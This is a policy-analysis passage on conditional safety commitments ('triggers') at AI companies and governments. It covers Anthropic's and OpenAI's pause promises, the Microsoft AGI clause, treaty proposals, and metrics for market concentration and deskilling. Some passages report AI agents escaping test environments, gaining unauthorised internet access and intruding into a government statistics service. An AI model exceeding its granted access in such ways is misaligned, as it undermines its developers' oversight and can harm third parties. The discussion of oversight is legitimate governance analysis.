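However, the declaration also supports his argument about incentives. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold after crossing it no longer meant a pause, and the evidence left room for doubt. Under version 3.4, once the threshold is crossed, the company plans to keep central records of all its important AI development, use AI to search them for threats, improve security, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish reports that an outsider reviews. These measures take a lot of work, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop training.

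The policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, it must hold back development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It must also hold back if all its leading rivals can make such a case and it lags behind them. These conditions are hard to meet because Anthropic seldom has clear evidence about what rivals are building in private. The promises resemble an offer to be careful when Anthropic would give up little by doing so, or when everyone else is already being careful.

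On November 30, Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic did not say its policy required the delay. The company was also under pressure because a former employee had publicly warned about its conduct and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices.

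Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. The rise counts against the assumption that investors always punish a delay, though one morning's trading can't show that pausing costs nothing. A short pause may even reassure investors that the company is less likely to cause a disaster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is an if-then promise without a threshold. He wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself, about a fifth of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

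Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals on October 6, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for doing so. So a public goal can affect behaviour without any threat of a pause. But the company chose goals it thought it could reach, and it met another, which was to launch some ambitious security projects, within six weeks of publishing the roadmap.

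### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a much larger promise in its April 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to individual agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

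In March 2026, a critic argued that this condition had been met. The argument holds only if a rival is likely to build AGI within two years, is ahead of OpenAI, and is safety-conscious. Forecasts and model rankings give some evidence on the first two points, but there is no agreed test for the third. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic, which might seem an obvious candidate, was not a safe AI lab. OpenAI can always answer that no rival qualifies, and its charter names nobody who could overrule it.

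OpenAI kept competing despite the argument. In April 2026 it published new principles that do not contain the promise. The omission suggests that the company now gives the promise little weight, though leaving it out does not revoke it. Honouring the promise would mean giving up a business into which investors have put many billions of dollars. Like any agreement to stop competing, it would also raise an antitrust problem.

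The promise might still have some legal force through OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's new for-profit company on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own thresholds.

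It is unclear whether protecting the mission also preserves the charter's specific promise. Bonta or a successor could argue that it does, while OpenAI could answer that the mission states a goal and the charter only described one way to reach it. In practice, enforcement depends on the attorney general. An ordinary ChatGPT user is unlikely to be able to sue. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets shareholders sue over its public purpose only if they hold a substantial stake, generally at least 2 percent, and those shareholders would lose a lot of money if OpenAI stopped competing. The foundation could replace the company's directors, but most of the foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board.

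The safety committee's power is more definite, but it is not a trigger. The committee may stop a release, but it is not required to do so when a measurement crosses a threshold. Because it can use its own judgment, it can act on dangers that no threshold describes, as long as its members are willing to use this power against their colleagues.

### The clause that would have cut off Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control, so that a commercial contract could not lock in one company's access to them.

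In this case, OpenAI had an incentive to declare the threshold crossed too early, because a declaration would have benefited it and hurt Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had good reason to want a stricter test. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed the year before to define AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. Such a figure is easier to check than human-level ability, but it has little to do with danger. A system could be very dangerous long before it earned that much, or could earn it by doing something ordinary.

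In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced the effect of a declaration by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and including models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods. In April 2026, before the panel had judged a declaration, the companies removed the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves.

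Neither company could rewrite this trigger alone because it was part of a contract. That protected it for seven years, longer than Anthropic's promise to pause lasted. But a contract protects a trigger only if the other party would lose by giving it up, and Microsoft, the only outsider whose consent OpenAI needed, gained from removing this one. The clause was supposedly for the public's benefit, but the public had no say in removing it.

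### Stopping after an accident

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access.

On this account, the September pause resulted from a judgement made after an incident, not from a preset threshold. The August pause looks similar, since it came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July. OpenAI's framework does set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company did not say that a model had crossed one. Florida's lawsuit may also have affected the timing of the September pause.

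Anthropic also paused some training between OpenAI's two pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, write that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

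These episodes show that leading developers can stop part of their work for a couple of weeks and survive, which is evidence against the common objection that competition makes any pause impossible. But a stop of 11 or 14 days is far less of a burden than the indefinite one that Anthropic's old policy could have required. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume.

An incident is a clearer indicator than a capability test, because it is much easier to tell whether a model has connected to a computer without permission than whether it could help to make a weapon. A company could set a trigger by promising, for example, to stop all similar training within an hour of discovering such a connection and to resume only after an outside review. OpenAI can now do part of this, since it can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But the company must first discover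 the incident, and OpenAI took days to notice the escape in July. The response would also come too late if the first incident did irreversible harm.

### When the law can enforce the promise

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The fines give companies some reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to promise less. One claim is that fear of legal liability led OpenAI to publish a narrower framework than it otherwise would have. The law does create that incentive, but this doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. The company could also have narrowed its framework because it changed its mind about which risks matter.

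In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only if a model also had a high degree of autonomy. Whoever was right, a lawyer who read that exchange would advise the company to write its next framework more cautiously.

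Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. According to version 3.4 of its voluntary policy, the policy is not designed to cover every legal duty, and the company deals with statutory definitions and thresholds in separate compliance frameworks. This separation lets the company discuss uncertain ideas in the voluntary document without turning each one into a legal obligation, but it also lets a company put its ambitious promises where regulators cannot easily enforce them.

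Liability can also make a company more candid. Anthropic made its November declaration in a filing for its sale of shares, and investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The version of November 10 contained the declaration, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Liability to investors may therefore have produced a clearer public statement than the safety policy did. Punishing companies for misleading statements of fact will tend to produce fuller reports, whereas they will tend to promise cautiously if the law punishes broken promises. A trigger needs both promises and reports, and fuller reports are easier to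 obtain.

### Do companies keep only the cheap ones?

| Commitment | Who judged | Was the condition met? | Cost of the response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's third-level safeguards | Anthropic | It could not rule this out | Moderate | It activated them after narrowing them |
| Anthropic's pause without higher safeguards | Anthropic | Not when it rewrote the rule | Very high | It removed the promise |
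| Anthropic's rewritten research threshold | Anthropic | Yes, by its own forecast | Moderate | It declared the threshold met |
| OpenAI's help for a safer rival | OpenAI | Disputed | Possibly the whole business | It left the promise out of its new principles |
| The AGI clause with Microsoft | OpenAI, then a panel | No declaration | High, for Microsoft | Both companies agreed to remove it |
| OpenAI's two pauses | OpenAI | No preset condition cited | About two weeks each | It paused and resumed |

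The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the Microsoft clause shows that the hypothesis should cover responses that burden anyone who can change the rule, not just the company that made the promise. No published rule required the pauses, so they do not count as triggers that companies honored. They do show that a company will sometimes accept a burden it never promised to take on, which the hypothesis does not predict.

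Four histories from two companies are thin evidence. Only two of the promises, OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's pause, would have required a large sacrifice from the company that made them. If companies kept such promises half the time and decided independently, both promises would still be broken one time in four. The decisions were not independent, because the two companies compete with each other and work in the same political climate.

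Time may also explain part of the pattern. Companies attached the most demanding responses to the most advanced capabilities, which take longest to arrive, so there are more years in which somebody can find a good reason to change those promises. Anthropic says it learned that its early thresholds were badly designed, which is probably true but also convenient for the company. A stronger test would compare a demanding promise with an easier one that the same company made at the same time and expected to fall due at the same time, but these cases include no such pair.

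They also provide little evidence about the other companies with published frameworks, some of which may have kept their promises without anyone noticing. All these triggers are voluntary. A statute might bind companies more firmly because only a legislature can amend it, although Congress rewrote its own deficit limits when they became painful to meet.

The four histories do rule out relying on an expensive promise merely because a company has published it. No company in them reached a threshold it had set in advance and then accepted a large loss because of it. Anthropic's delay of November 30 could come closest if it lasts well beyond January, but the decision would still rest on Amodei's judgement and not on the rule.

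## Proposals that an AI threshold should start international talks

A company that pauses AI development cannot make its rivals pause too, but a government can within its borders. Several proposals would have governments promise in advance to stop, inspect or negotiate when AI reaches a threshold. Governments may accept talks more readily than a break-up or a ban, because talks commit nobody to a particular outcome. It is much less clear that the leading country would pause development to hold them.

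### A one-month pause and a convention

William MacAskill sketched one such plan in a note that Forethought published in 2026. It concerns what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He describes the note as work in progress, in a line of research that he does not currently plan to pursue. The plan has four steps:

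1. A panel of leading experts decides when the intelligence explosion has begun. Benchmarks for AI capability, AI investment and the wider economy guide the panel but do not bind it.
2. The United States, which has promised this in advance, pauses frontier AI development for a month.
3. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause their own frontier development and refrain from aggression, such as stealing model weights.
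4. The delegates draft treaties on problems that have little or no regulation so far.

The agenda would include limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and ways to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States would still have the final say. He compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations and says the Americans wrote almost all of the UN charter.

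A month is very little time to write rules that might last for centuries, and hurried treaties could themselves create lock-in. The convention might do more good by postponing decisions. MacAskill suggests, for example, that it could extend the pause or restrict claims on space resources, leaving their ownership undecided for now. He does not specify who would appoint the experts, and a panel that one president could dismiss would be easy to silence.

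### Early enough and late enough

MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country has far more power than all the others. Until one country has that much power, others can still threaten to steal model weights, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the leading country has a reason to bargain. But he also wants the threshold to come late enough for political leaders to see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and for AI to give the delegates useful advice.

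These two conditions may leave only a short window. Suppose leaders take the danger seriously once the pace of AI progress has doubled, and rivals lose their leverage once it has risen eightfold. The window lasts a year if the pace doubles every six months, but only two months if it doubles every month. Organising a convention could use up most of those two months.

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for a doubled pace. Such a panel would weigh evidence of this kind, but none exists to rule on it, and the United States has not promised to pause.

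A declared threshold would also give a gradual change a date, which MacAskill thinks would make it easier for politicians to act and for the public to rally. Researchers could prepare for it, much as most of the work on a new country's constitution often happens before the convention meets. A reader of the note replied that the explosion might never come, and that governments waiting for it could neglect dangers that build gradually. This is a good objection to relying on a single trigger, since frontier concentration and the loss of fallback capacity could become serious without an explosion.

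### Would the leader stop?

A country that expects to gain overwhelming power by continuing has little reason to pause. MacAskill answers that a pause would reduce the risk that rivals steal the country's models, cut off its supplies or attack first. He adds that political leaders may fear an upheaval that could cost them their position, and that they do not act only on narrow national interest.

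The leader would also lose little of its lead by pausing if it were far enough ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. On that estimate, a one-month pause would use up a sixth of the lead if China carried on, and none of it if China paused too. If the lead were only two months, the same pause would risk half of it. MacAskill accepts that the plan might fail in that case.

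But a promise to pause may be unreliable by the time it applies. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They give two reasons rivals might doubt it. The gains from breaking the promise may grow enormously as American power grows, and the people in government or their aims may change. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

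The same reasoning applies to the treaties the convention would produce. MacAskill replies that the United States might honour them anyway, or that the treaties could require any further AI development to go through an international project. The second answer is better, but other countries would have to secure this while they still had leverage. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals doubt that AI will bring such dominance, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

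MacAskill also imagines a union of computer scientists who would refuse to continue their research after the threshold unless the United States kept its promise. This would let people outside the government enforce it. But the union would lose leverage as AI took over its members' work, which is likely to be happening around the time the panel declares the threshold crossed.

The talks could also start too late if AI went from the threshold to overwhelming capability within weeks. MacAskill considers such speed very unlikely and expects the change to take months or a few years. He suggests that countries could agree beforehand to start the pause on the day of the declaration. That would remove the delay, but countries would need a way to verify the pause from the first day. Inspectors would need time to find the world's AI chips, so governments would have to do much of the work long before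 the declaration.

### Inspections before a halt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses a more ordinary indicator, the amount of computation used to train a model. Training above a threshold would lead to audits by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would examine a model's inner workings during its development, while accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development stopped.

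The institutes would also set the threshold. The thresholds in the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a factor of 10,000. A low threshold would do little harm, because the first response is only an inspection.

The treaty is vague about what happens when an audit is inconclusive. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a halt follows only if they determine that it does. Many audits will establish neither. Britain's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. The treaty therefore needs a rule for such cases, such as halting training until the institutes are satisfied.

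Secrecy is another difficulty, because an institute may be able to inspect closely only the models that companies develop in its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and each government would have to trust the other's findings. The treaty would work only if both countries joined.

The treaty also covers dangerous models rather than who holds power, so a company could control nearly all frontier AI without causing a halt, as long as its models passed the audits.

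### The case against waiting for a trigger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause a catastrophe, wants governments to restrict development now. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ operations by 2025. The ban would therefore affect leading companies as soon as it took effect.

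Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so a threshold meant to come just before the danger could come after it. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips, and states may build secret facilities.

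Better algorithms also make later enforcement harder. The draft agreement would put any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, keeping the same level of protection would mean monitoring groups of about five chips after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would need monitoring. This is why the agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training.

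| | MacAskill's convention | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | Experts declare an intelligence explosion | A training run exceeds a computing threshold | Governments adopt the agreement |
| First response | A one-month American pause and talks | Audits | A ban on large training runs |
| When restrictions end | After a month, unless the convention extends them | Not specified | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

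The case against waiting is persuasive about verification. Governments can locate chips and test inspection methods now, at modest expense, and every conditional plan needs this work too. The case for an immediate ban is less persuasive, because a ban would give up real benefits on the basis of a forecast that many experts dispute. The draft would also give an executive council of the United States and China control over the world's most important technology. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but the council could use that year to make sure the country left without the capacity to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that this arrangement carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think racing ahead carries more.

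MIRI's plan also has to wait for political will, which MIRI admits does not yet exist. It suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could supply it. The response is ready, but no threshold determines when governments have to consider it. The delay may already have weakened the plan, which was meant to take effect before AI could substantially automate AI research. Anthropic's November declaration suggests that little of that time is left.

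### What a duty to consult can do

A duty to consult obliges countries to meet, but not to act afterwards. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, for example, requires NATO's members to consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. The member that asks for a meeting doesn't have to prove anything or win a vote.

Even so, these meetings can lead to action. In February 2003, before the Iraq war began, France, Germany and Belgium were blocking plans to defend Turkey against a possible Iraqi attack. Turkey invoked Article 4, and within a week NATO approved the planning through a committee on which France did not sit. In September 2025, Poland asked for consultations after Russian drones entered its airspace, and two days later NATO announced a mission to strengthen its eastern defences. The allies might have acted without Article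 4 in both cases. But the duty to consult meant that no ally could refuse to discuss the problem, and it put every government under pressure to state its position.

Because a meeting is a small burden, the threshold for calling one can be low, as with a disclosure duty, and governments have little reason to dispute the measurement. But governments can also consult instead of acting, as the EU did with its repeated hearings on Hungary. One remedy is to require each government to publish, within perhaps two weeks, whether it accepts the evidence and what it intends to do. A duty to consult would also help rivals less than it helps NATO's members, who are allies with a permanent headquarters and shared military plans.

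### The American-Chinese incident channel

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

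Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who staffs the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning. The agreement thus provides for a warning but sets no threshold for giving one. In June, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. The published statements do not make clear whether the United States would have to report such an intrusion if it happened in China. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake an accident for an attack.

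Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

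An unwritten arrangement can easily disappear when officials change. The US and Chinese governments held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The delegations were also badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts meeting with Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

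A short written rule would make the new channel much more useful. Each government could, for instance, promise to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory had broken into a computer in the other country, and name permanent offices to send and receive the warnings. This would be much more modest than MacAskill's pause. Bessent also said, in the interview in which he praised the military understanding, that American companies needed to keep their technological lead.

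### A promise to share extreme profits

MacAskill's agenda includes the question of how people will keep economic power once AI can do their work. Companies could settle part of this in advance, without waiting for governments to meet. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes a trigger tied to economic concentration, in which AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a share of their profits if those profits ever exceed a set fraction of world output.

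In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It owes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that made $240 billion in profit would owe $1.2 billion. One that made $2.4 trillion, or 2 percent of world output, would owe about $251 billion.

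The indicator has several advantages. Large companies already publish audited profits, and a fraction of world output stays meaningful as the economy grows. A company that thinks such profits unlikely would also expect to pay little as a result of signing. But a company could keep its reported profits low by spending everything on expansion. One that earned 2 percent of world output would also have the best lawyers and great political influence when the first large payment fell due.

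OpenAI made a similar arrangement in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, long before any investor had reached it, and gave the nonprofit shares instead. Even a company that honoured a windfall clause in full would keep its market position, so the clause would spread wealth without making the concentration of power easier to undo.

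## Three triggers worked through: market concentration, fallback capacity, elections

The three rules below cover frontier concentration, fallback capacity and electoral competition. Each is written out in full because no one can test an incomplete rule for weaknesses. They are illustrations that no government has adopted, and most of their numbers are guesses.

| Part | Frontier concentration | Fallback capacity | Electoral competition |
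|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | One company's share of the computing power that frontier developers control | Working days until staff deliver a minimum service without AI | Listed events, plus expert ratings |
| Threshold | 40% for two quarters in a row | More than five days, in two drills | One event, or a fall of a tenth of the scale in two of three ratings |
| Monitor | A statistical office that reports to the legislature | The national audit office | A panel of foreign experts with fixed terms |
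| Response | A pause on acquisitions and exclusive chip contracts, and a 12-month market investigation | Publication within 30 days, with a recovery plan | A meeting of foreign ministers within 30 days, after which each government publishes its position |
| Enforcer | The antitrust agency, or state attorneys general if it misses a deadline | The service's regulator | Any member government, without a vote |
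| Escape clause | Four of five commissioners vote to lift the pause | One 90-day postponement in an emergency | One 30-day delay after a disaster |
| Ends when | The share stays below 30% for four quarters | Two drills in a row succeed | Observers find the next national election competitive |

### Frontier concentration and antitrust action

No official statistics show who uses the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

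| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

If these five developers are the whole market, the HHI is about 2,219, well above the 1,800 threshold in the American merger guidelines. The index is that high mostly because it counts only five developers. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so no market of five can fall below 1,800. Adding a sixth developer of average size would lower the index to about 1,820.

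Other definitions change the answer much more:

| Market | Largest known share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power the five developers use | OpenAI, 28% | 2,219 |
| All AI computing power, by user | OpenAI, 10–15% | About 430 from the five developers |
| All AI computing power, by owner | Google, about 25% | At least 1,150 |
| The single best model | Its developer, 100% | 10,000 |

The second row relies on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which puts the five developers' combined use at less than half of the world total. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* gives Google's share. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures because they rent nearly all their chips.

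Revenue would be a more familiar measure, but the OECD notes that market shares in AI are hard to obtain. The published figures aren't comparable either. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts as revenue the full amount customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counted only 20 percent of such sales before 2026. If two developers each sold $10 billion directly and $5 billion through partners, they would report $15 billion and $11 billion under these two methods. In a market with no other developers, these equal companies would appear to have shares of 58 and 42 percent.

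Counting leading models has the opposite problem, because the ranking changes too quickly. The OECD finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. The count also depends on how far behind a model can be and still be included. In October 2026, the best downloadable model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A three-month limit would exclude that model, while a one-year limit would include it and make the market look far more open.

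The illustration uses computing power because it changes more slowly than rankings and a monitor can check it against chip sales and electricity use. It counts the chips a company controls, so the monitor would need a legal definition of control. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, which is fine for research but would not hold up in court. Its estimates for December also came out nine months later, a long delay given that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025.

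Crossing 40 percent would start the pause and the investigation. If the investigators found that the company's position was becoming hard to undo, the law would presume that a remedy was needed. The company could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that rivals had enough chips on order to catch up. If it failed to do so, a court would choose the remedy, which could be anything from releasing reserved chips to a break-up.

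An automatic break-up is much harder to justify. Suppose a company's true share is 40 percent and the monitor's error is as large as Epoch's for OpenAI. The measured share could then range from about 32 to 46 percent, even with perfect figures for its rivals. An investigation can correct a mistake of that size, but a split company is difficult to put back together. Both successors could keep copies of the models, but someone would have to decide how to divide the researchers and chip contracts, because no formula can do that.

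The most likely cause of a false alarm is a company building earlier than its rivals. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If its computing power also tripled while the other four companies' doubled, its share would rise from 28 to 37 percent in a year. If theirs grew by only 75 percent, OpenAI would cross the threshold, but might fall back below it as soon as its rivals' data centres opened. The two-quarter rule would filter out only the shortest such leads.

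Here too, companies are most likely to evade the trigger by moving work onto a partner's computers. Epoch AI says its estimate for a developer may change by 10 to 25 percent depending on how it treats models hosted by partners. A company with a 44 percent share could get down to 39 percent by moving a fifth of its computing power to a partner outside the count. Counting every chip that runs a company's models would prevent this, but could count some chips twice, since SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A better rule is to assign each chip to whoever can decide what runs on it.

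The response becomes useless once no rival could take over the company's customers, even with a court's help. By then the enforcer would also have good reason to fear retaliation. One warning sign would be a technical lead longer than the 12 months the investigation takes. The gap of 6 to 7 months suggests that no company had such a lead by October 2026, at least among released models. The gap does not cover models that companies keep for their own use.

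### Fallback capacity and disclosure

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills by working with AI comes from Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021, after which the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

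Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Both declines could be due to a change in patients or to a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

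A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
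| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

With differences between patients adjusted for, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the experienced doctors' results are still consistent with a fall to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review covering clinical reasoning generally, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The danger is plausible enough to measure, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that every service that adopts AI is losing its fallback capacity.

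The Norwegian trial also shows how a *withdrawal drill* could work. The operator switches the AI off and measures what the staff can still do. Small changes in skill are hard to detect this way. A hospital would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. The illustration therefore uses a coarser measure, the time until staff can deliver a minimum service.

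Suppose a tax office has to process 6,000 returns a day to pay refunds on time. Auditors switch off its AI without warning. The staff process 4,000 returns on the first day and 300 more each day after that, so they reach only 5,200 on the fifth day and fail the drill. At that rate they would reach the minimum on the eighth day, with a backlog of 7,700 returns. The drill compares staff with the minimum instead of the office's normal output because AI may have raised normal output to 12,000. Staff who can still process 6,000 returns without AI would then fall to half of normal output even if they had lost no skill.

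Doctors may miss polyps during a drill. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found them in about 3 fewer patients per 100 after losing the AI, so a hospital should have someone review the recordings with AI afterwards. An emergency department would need a limit in hours instead of days, and could run the drill in a simulation.

European banks already work under similar rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms set recovery times for their systems and test their continuity plans at least once a year. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its business. European supervisors designate critical suppliers according to how many financial firms depend on them and how easily those firms could switch. They named the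 first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information, and as a last resort they can make banks stop using it. But the Act doesn't require a bank to publish the result of a failed test.

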